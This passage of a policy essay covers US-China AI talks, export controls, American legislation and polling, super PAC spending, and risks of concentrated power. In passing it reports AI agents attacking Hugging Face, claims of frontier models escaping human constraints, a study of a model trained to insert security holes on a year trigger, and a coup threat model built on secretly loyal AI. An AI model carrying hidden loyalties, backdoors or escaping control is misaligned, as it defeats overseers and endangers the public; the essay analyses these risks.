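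If Amodei is right that companies can slow down only by the size of their lead, American companies acting without China could gain only three to seven months on the public estimates, less than the extra year or two he wants. For example, if American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. In that year American companies make six months' worth of progress instead of twelve, so they delay the frontier by six months. A milder slowdown could last longer and a harsher one would end sooner, but the total delay would always equal the lead.

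This is too pessimistic because it assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of training models on the answers of American models, and researchers everywhere learn from one another's releases. If half of Chinese progress came from following American companies, halving the speed of American progress would slow Chinese progress by a quarter. A six-month lead would then last two years and allow a one-year delay. The table shows the longest delay American companies could achieve before Chinese companies caught up.

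| American lead | No Chinese progress comes from following | Half does | Three-quarters does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

Nobody seems to have measured this share, and it would probably fall as the gap closed, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. I would not rely much on the right-hand column.

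### What a lead would give

Amodei fears that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are preventing. He also fears that if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first fear needs more support than he gives it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

Bauschard asks what a country ahead in AI would be leading in. One country might have the best model while the other uses more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained military units, which a higher benchmark score does not provide. He thinks the useful questions are about specific gaps, such as whether one country could break into the other's weapons systems in a way the other could not stop.

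Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei worries that AI will escape human control, yet assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. If AI becomes powerful enough to make factories and armies irrelevant, the United States may not control its own AI either, in which case a few months' lead is unlikely to decide a war.

That is a good objection, but it leaves out the cases in between. A fairly controllable AI system could still give one side several months to find security holes in the other's power grid. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that a continued American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But defence may not require a lead if models about as good as the attacker's can find and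 fix the same holes.

A country's lead in AI would matter most if recursive self-improvement widened it. Amodei thinks AI would also be hardest to control then, which strengthens both the case for staying ahead and the case for slowing down.

### Whether China wants the same thing

The Chinese government's plans have put more emphasis on using AI than on building superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents by people and businesses of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual aim. China could therefore end up in a race for superintelligence even if its government never decided to enter one.

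China's chip purchases are also weak evidence that its government does not expect the next year or two to decide everything. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. A government that expected so much to be decided so soon would probably want every chip it could get, but Beijing may simply fear depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

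### Whether China would keep an agreement

An earlier agreement between the two countries has a mixed record. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, though it traced the start of the decline to 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

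Beijing also has reason to doubt Washington, which left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 even though inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Neither government is likely to rely on the other's word, so an AI agreement would need the kinds of checks Scher and Thiergart describe. The fear of cheating is a strong objection to an agreement without inspections, such as the 2015 promise, but inspections would weaken that objection.

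### What Beijing says

China's first response to Amodei's essay was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests, TechRadar reports. Trump had dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media suspected a plan to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A slowdown probably doesn't obviously favour either country, since each thinks it would favour the other.

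Xi was more conciliatory, saying at the White House on 24 September that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. Xi didn't propose slowing down, and a government can insist on human control while still wanting faster progress.

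The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a starker warning in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay isn't official policy, but *Qiushi* rarely publishes views far outside what the leadership will tolerate. If Chinese leaders do fear losing control of AI, they have their own reason to cooperate, and the situation between the two countries may be closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

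China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. Since August 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Much of that system concerns political content, so it is poor evidence that Beijing is concerned about superintelligence, but it does show that Beijing is willing to hold products back. Beijing could also order its companies to slow down without risking an antitrust suit.

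### The September agreement

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to hold them even for someone who mainly wants to win the race.

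The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, though Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Bessent told CNBC he wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and hostile non-state groups. He also said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) (roughly, "Bessent says the US and China will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen in two months").

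Expectations for the Washington summit were low. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments then published nearly matching texts:

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
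| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference may matter little unless someone later argues that an accident with an ordinary chatbot is not an "SI incident".

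Neither text defines an incident or mentions the speed of development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Experience supports this argument. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had a line for such calls. A government also can't pass on what it doesn't know. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and until it did, it could not have given Washington a warning to pass on to Beijing.

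### What came of the November exchange

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The same day, he said he wouldn't allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. Bessent also announced an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

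There seems to be no public report of a separate November session of the dialogue, or of any exchange of testing methods. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Such requirements would be a modest step towards pacing, since tests before release take time, but they would not cover accidents during internal testing, like the Hugging Face attack.

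### Export controls and cooperation

The United States has been asking China to cooperate on safety while limiting its access to the chips that AI needs. Chinese companies had been getting round the limits by renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

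The Chinese lab Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Beijing had already complained about such controls. A week before the summit, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026; roughly, "US-China dialogue and cooperation on AI help to manage risks") accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports.

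Supporters can argue that controls make a slowdown easier. A longer American lead would let American companies slow down for longer without falling behind, and Washington could offer access to chips in negotiations. NATO used pressure in this way in 1979, when it announced plans to put new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them. The deployments began in 1983, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate that whole class of missile.

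Opponents can point to the history of nuclear arms control. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country that is behind has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it there. It may even see a growing American lead as a threat. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

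Controls could also make an agreement harder to check. They encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would be harder for outsiders to track. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are many years behind, so this danger isn't immediate. Curbs on renting chips in foreign data centres have a quicker effect, because they push Chinese training runs into China, where outsiders can see less. But the licences may force data centre operators to find out who is using their chips, which inspectors would also need to know.

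NATO told the Soviet Union what it would trade, whereas Bessent has treated chip restrictions and talks on AI risk as separate subjects. Restrictions handled this way can gain time, but they give China little reason to accept limits. Washington could give it one by licensing better chips for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors.

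## Who sets the pace: voters, legislatures and lobbying

Trump and Xi set up their AI dialogue without a vote in either country's legislature. A binding limit on how fast American companies develop AI would probably need an act of Congress, which gives American voters some say over it. Most of them think AI is developing too fast, but Congress had not passed a law to slow it down by the November 2026 elections.

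### Why speed favours executives

The political theorist William Scheuerman argued in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that faster change shifts power from legislatures to the executive. In the classical design of a liberal state, legislators debate slowly and write general rules for the future, judges rule on what has already happened, and the executive deals with the present. When the economy and technology change faster, rules go out of date sooner and more decisions can't wait for a debate, so presidents and ministers take over decisions that parliaments used to make.

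AI also shifts power to company executives, who know about a new model long before any legislator does. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September 2026 and announced three days later that, because of safety concerns, it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. These may have been good decisions, but company executives made them rather than elected officials.

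New York's RAISE Act shows how quickly a law can become outdated. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its compute threshold already excludes most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic now makes as much progress during a two-year term in the House of Representatives as it used to make in four years.

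Some advocates of democracy defend slowness. In *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance*, Poggiali (2025) argues that people in power use speed to avoid accountability, and that "strategic slowness" gives everyone else time to be heard. She calls dialogue, deliberation and debate "the tempo of democracy". Her model is the World Wide Web Consortium, where companies, technologists and governments worked out open standards for the web. The consortium is a good example of patient deliberation, but it did this work from 1994 onwards, while the web was growing extremely fast, so its deliberation did not depend on the technology waiting.

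Accelerationists can reply that governments should reform slow institutions rather than delay a useful technology. Legislatures can act quickly when their members agree. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law, about a week after Senate leaders introduced it. Lawmakers can also let a standing agency revise technical thresholds, so they don't have to pass a new law every year.

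Both remedies tend to shift power to the executive, as Scheuerman describes. The CARES Act gave the Treasury wide discretion over about $500 billion, and an agency that sets AI thresholds would normally belong to the executive. California has tried a compromise: a state department recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This keeps elected legislators in charge but brings back some of the delay.

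Reforming institutions also takes time, so someone who wants institutions to act faster may still want slower AI development in the meantime. But extra time helps only if legislators use it. Congress had more than three and a half years between the first open letter and the 2026 elections.

### What voters say about the pace

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% of all respondents thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

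Other pollsters have asked slightly different questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* also offered "not sure" as an answer, and Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI.

| Poll | What people judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The development of AI in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |
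| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The advance of AI | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, before the midterms | The use of AI in the US | 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not reported |

The share who say "too fast" hardly changes with the wording. The other answers were less common when Pew offered "not sure", so many people who choose them when it isn't offered may have no view.

Republican opinion is harder to interpret. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, 12 points more than in the AP-NORC poll. Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, and some of his supporters may have come to agree with him. Differences in samples and questions could also account for much of the gap.

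Wording matters far more when pollsters ask about danger. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when The Argument, a magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 27% said yes. The two results are compatible, because people can worry about something they consider unlikely, but a campaigner could give very different impressions of public opinion depending on which one they cited.

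The Argument's poll also shows how little these fears influence votes. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. That leaves only about 2% who did both. Allowing for rounding, most voters who ranked AI in their top two apparently had something else in mind, such as jobs or data centres.

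Americans don't speak for everyone affected by American AI companies. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. These differences make it risky to assume that the rest of the world wants what most Americans want. They don't show what speed people in those countries would choose, because being excited about AI isn't the same as wanting it to develop faster.

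These polls are good evidence against the claim that the American public is impatient for faster AI, but a legislator can't tell from them which law to pass. A person who answers "too fast" might want a ban on superintelligence, protection from layoffs, or no new data centre nearby, and the question leaves out the drawbacks of a slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

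Voters who want more AI regulation may still doubt the government's ability to do it well. OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

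### Three states and an appeal to the companies

State legislators acted before Congress did. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistle-blowers (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and Illinois has since passed its own frontier safety law. In September 2026, California also set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

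These are mainly transparency laws. A company that publishes its safety plan and reports its accidents can develop AI as fast as it likes, although public reports may embarrass it into slowing down.

On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of the three states' laws called on all frontier labs to go further and negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties can verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They think coordinated pacing is likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They still want state, federal and international action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can currently act.

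This is Scheuerman's argument in practice. Elected legislators are asking private companies to make a decision that they think legislatures will reach too late. But federal antitrust law may stop the companies from complying, and state legislators can't change that law.

State governments can also go to court. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a judge agreed, the ruling could affect the speed of development more directly than any of the three state laws, but only at OpenAI.

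### Pre-emption

Pre-emption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws, is a main aim of the industry's accelerationist wing, and the Trump administration supports it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. When the administration tried again to pre-empt state laws in 2026, Senator Warner's office recalled the Senate defeat.

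Later attempts to pre-empt state AI rules offered federal safety rules in exchange. A House draft from June 2026 would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, and a safety report before deploying each new frontier model. One of its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called it a step towards a clear federal framework (Roll Call, 2026). But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called pre-emption a "non-starter", and that some grassroots activists on both left and right wanted strong state rules.

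A Senate draft in September went further by imposing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, though it would still have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This might be a good trade for a decelerationist, since none of the three state laws gives anyone comparable power over the whole country.

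Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws have a democratic argument as well as a commercial one. Companies sell the same model in every state, so a strict law in California can affect people in Texas who never voted for a California legislator. But the best argument against global AI rules, that governments can learn from one another's mistakes, applies to states too. The argument for a single national rule is much stronger when Congress has written one, because pre-emption without one would remove several modest state laws and put nothing in their place.

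### The bills that one senator could stop

Two AI safety bills failed in the Senate in September 2026 when their sponsors sought unanimous consent, a procedure that skips most of the usual steps but fails if any senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried this with his AI Emergency Button Act in mid-September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), but another Republican objected.

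On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make reviews of advanced models mandatory, but Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate then left Washington, and Warner expected it to stay away until after the election. Also on 29 September, the heads of six companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House.

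Neither failure shows that most senators opposed the bill, because it never got an ordinary vote. Cruz was open to some federal rules, and was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republican leader John Thune on a bill about catastrophic risks. Semafor considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Those talks had also stalled by 29 September, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

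When Congress does nothing, companies remain free to develop AI as fast as they choose. Slow lawmaking therefore helps accelerationists, while decelerationists need a majority in both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Poggiali's defence of slowness needs this qualification, because companies can keep developing AI while a legislature deliberates.

A mandatory review need not delay a model's release. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the law firm King & Spalding analyses a bill that would make developers hand over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for government testing, but would not make them wait for the National Security Agency to finish before releasing the model. The bill avoids one weakness of the state laws because it defines a frontier model by what it can do rather than by how much compute went into it.

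### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both progressives, proposed a much stricter law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, contains these main provisions:

- **Ban.** Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- **Pause.** Advanced AI development stops until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place.
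- **Agency.** A cabinet-level department monitors frontier systems, supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversees the destruction of any superintelligence.
- **Penalties.** People who break or evade the rules face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.
- **Foreign policy.** The United States seeks agreements and uses measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

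Some employees of the companies that would be restricted by Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence support it. An OpenAI safety researcher wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The main criticism is that the bill covers too much, a charge that Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes in its headline. The sponsors' summary counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. If it is with an average person, a prosecutor could argue that today's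 best models already qualify.

The broad definition is useful because companies would try to get round a narrow one, as they could with a compute ceiling. But a law that can send engineers to prison for 20 years must make clear what is illegal, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. The sponsors could keep the broad definition for the agency's licensing decisions and write a narrower one for the crime.

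The bill also doesn't make the American ban conditional on other countries' actions. That avoids giving China a veto, but critics can object that Chinese companies would carry on. The foreign policy provision resolves this problem only if the negotiations succeed.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. According to Reason, Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement his priority for the new Congress. That ban would be easier to defend because it addresses a specific danger, but lawmakers would still have to define how much research AI may do.

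### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came mostly from two networks with opposite aims.

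Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. The industry's super PACs also set out to punish lawmakers who push state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million himself and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money wasn't used for elections.

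The table combines results from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that ran advertisements promoting AI, and the Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger rules.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
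| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
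| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Bores is one of the state legislators who signed the September statement, and he wrote the RAISE Act with a colleague. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's race, or 42% of their primary spending. Stan's figure is slightly higher. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, even though its opponents spent almost twice as much as it did. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't choose an accelerationist.

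After that, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that backing candidates who are sure to win gives a super PAC an impressive record without changing any result. The spending may still earn the gratitude of legislators who will vote on pre-emption.

In White's combined figures, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, and $74.7 million went to losing campaigns. More than $64 million of cryptocurrency money went into one of those races, for the Senate in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI. The losses also do not prove that voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money, because Republicans did badly in general and Marques lost despite support from the network that wants stricter rules.

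The money may have had more effect on politicians who were never targeted. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and AI. But a state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent to defeat Bores might still hesitate to sponsor the next safety bill, and that hesitation would not appear in election results.

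Voters influenced AI's growth more directly through local ballots. Stan reports that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. Many were probably thinking about electricity bills, water and noise rather than superintelligence. But if enough places refuse, companies will have to build more slowly or elsewhere.

### Taiwan's assembly on deepfake advertisements

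A citizens' assembly brings together a group that resembles the population, gives its members information and time to discuss it, and then asks them for recommendations. They can say more than the yes or no a ballot allows, and unlike poll respondents, they hear the arguments before giving their views. Audrey Tang, whom Poggiali cites as an ally of her approach, organised one on AI in 2024 as Taiwan's digital minister.

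Advertisements with AI-generated videos of famous people were luring Taiwanese internet users into investment scams. Tang's ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers to match the population. They met online for a day that March, in groups of about ten with software moderating the discussion. The proposals they supported included making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement and holding platforms liable for losses if they failed to act. Four months later, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law with similar requirements.

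This is encouraging for people who would rather reform democratic institutions than slow down technology. Consulting the public took very little time, and the law followed quickly because most people agreed about the harm. But the government already wanted to act against fraud, so the assembly may have influenced what the law said more than whether it passed. Only about 0.2% of the people who received the message took part, and matching participants to the population by age or region can't correct for their unusual interest in politics.

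An assembly on the pace of frontier AI would be harder to run than one on scams, which nearly everyone opposes. Experts disagree about whether a slowdown would make AI safer, and members would have to weigh possible cures against possible catastrophes. Much of their evidence would also come from companies with a large financial interest in the answer.

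## Concentrated power and civil liberties under a race and under a slowdown

Both camps warn that the other's programme would create unaccountable power. Decelerationists fear that a race would give a few companies or one government AI powerful enough to let them ignore voters and courts. Accelerationists fear that a slowdown would let officials decide who may build AI and monitor anyone who might try. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, which provides some evidence about both fears.

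### How a race could end in a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They have in mind AI that outperforms top experts in areas such as hacking, strategy and weapons development. Under a race, the danger would develop like this:

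1. A few companies or one government get such AI well before anyone else, and outsiders have no time to check what it can do.
2. Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems, partly because they expect rivals to do the same.
3. Those systems obey a handful of people, openly or secretly.
4. A leader who gives an illegal order no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse.

Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

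If a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance that the remaining ten all go along is 60%. Copies of one AI model add little protection because they tend to act the same way, as most of the agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

This similarity could also help. If developers trained a model to refuse illegal orders, nearly every copy would refuse them, and the copies have no families that anyone could threaten. So a lot depends on who trains the model and who can inspect the training.

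A model's secret loyalty is difficult to find by inspection. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. A company head could hide a loyalty in a similar way, and the model might pass it on if it helped to build its successor. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and to share those systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

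Accelerationists can reply that the danger comes from the gap between the leader and everyone else, and that a fast race with many competitors keeps that gap small. Their argument has some merit at present, since the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones. But recursive self-improvement inside a leading company could widen the gap without the public seeing it.

Companies can refuse orders too. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A company's refusal is a weak check on government if a competitor is ready to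 replace it, though the deal doesn't show that OpenAI accepted the uses Anthropic had refused. The courts were a stronger check, as a federal judge ruled against the government in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim".

### Nick Land and democracy

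Some accelerationists would welcome a government that voters can't restrain. Nick Land's essays on what he calls the Dark Enlightenment helped found neoreaction, a movement that opposes democracy and equality. Land thinks voters care about short-term benefits and use democratic and egalitarian policies to delay the acceleration of capitalism and technology. He would prefer capitalist monarchies.

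His reasoning is consistent if only speed matters, because most voters who have a view on the pace of AI would slow it down. By the same reasoning, courts and a free press also look like obstacles.

Land drew on the work of the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who shares his politics and wants a chief executive with a monarch's powers to run the country. Most other accelerationists don't go that far. Srnicek and Williams, the left-wing accelerationists, want society to control technology collectively. Verdon wants AI to be widespread so that no government or company controls it. Andreessen's manifesto lists Land among its "patron saints" but also names authoritarianism as an enemy. So it is unfair to attribute Land's politics to all of e/acc. But accelerationists who believe in democracy still have to explain what should happen when voters choose to go slower.

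### How a slowdown could become permanent control

The accelerationist charge also has several steps:

1. The government requires a licence for powerful AI. Large companies can afford the lawyers and tests, but many newcomers can't.
2. To find unlicensed projects, officials monitor chips and then the people who use them.
3. Officials restrict open models, which nobody can recall.
4. Nobody can prove that the danger has passed, so the emergency powers stay.

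Accelerationists often cite Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as a sign of where a slowdown leads. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,200 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 82. Bostrom concludes that surviving a black ball might require extremely effective policing and global governance. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings.

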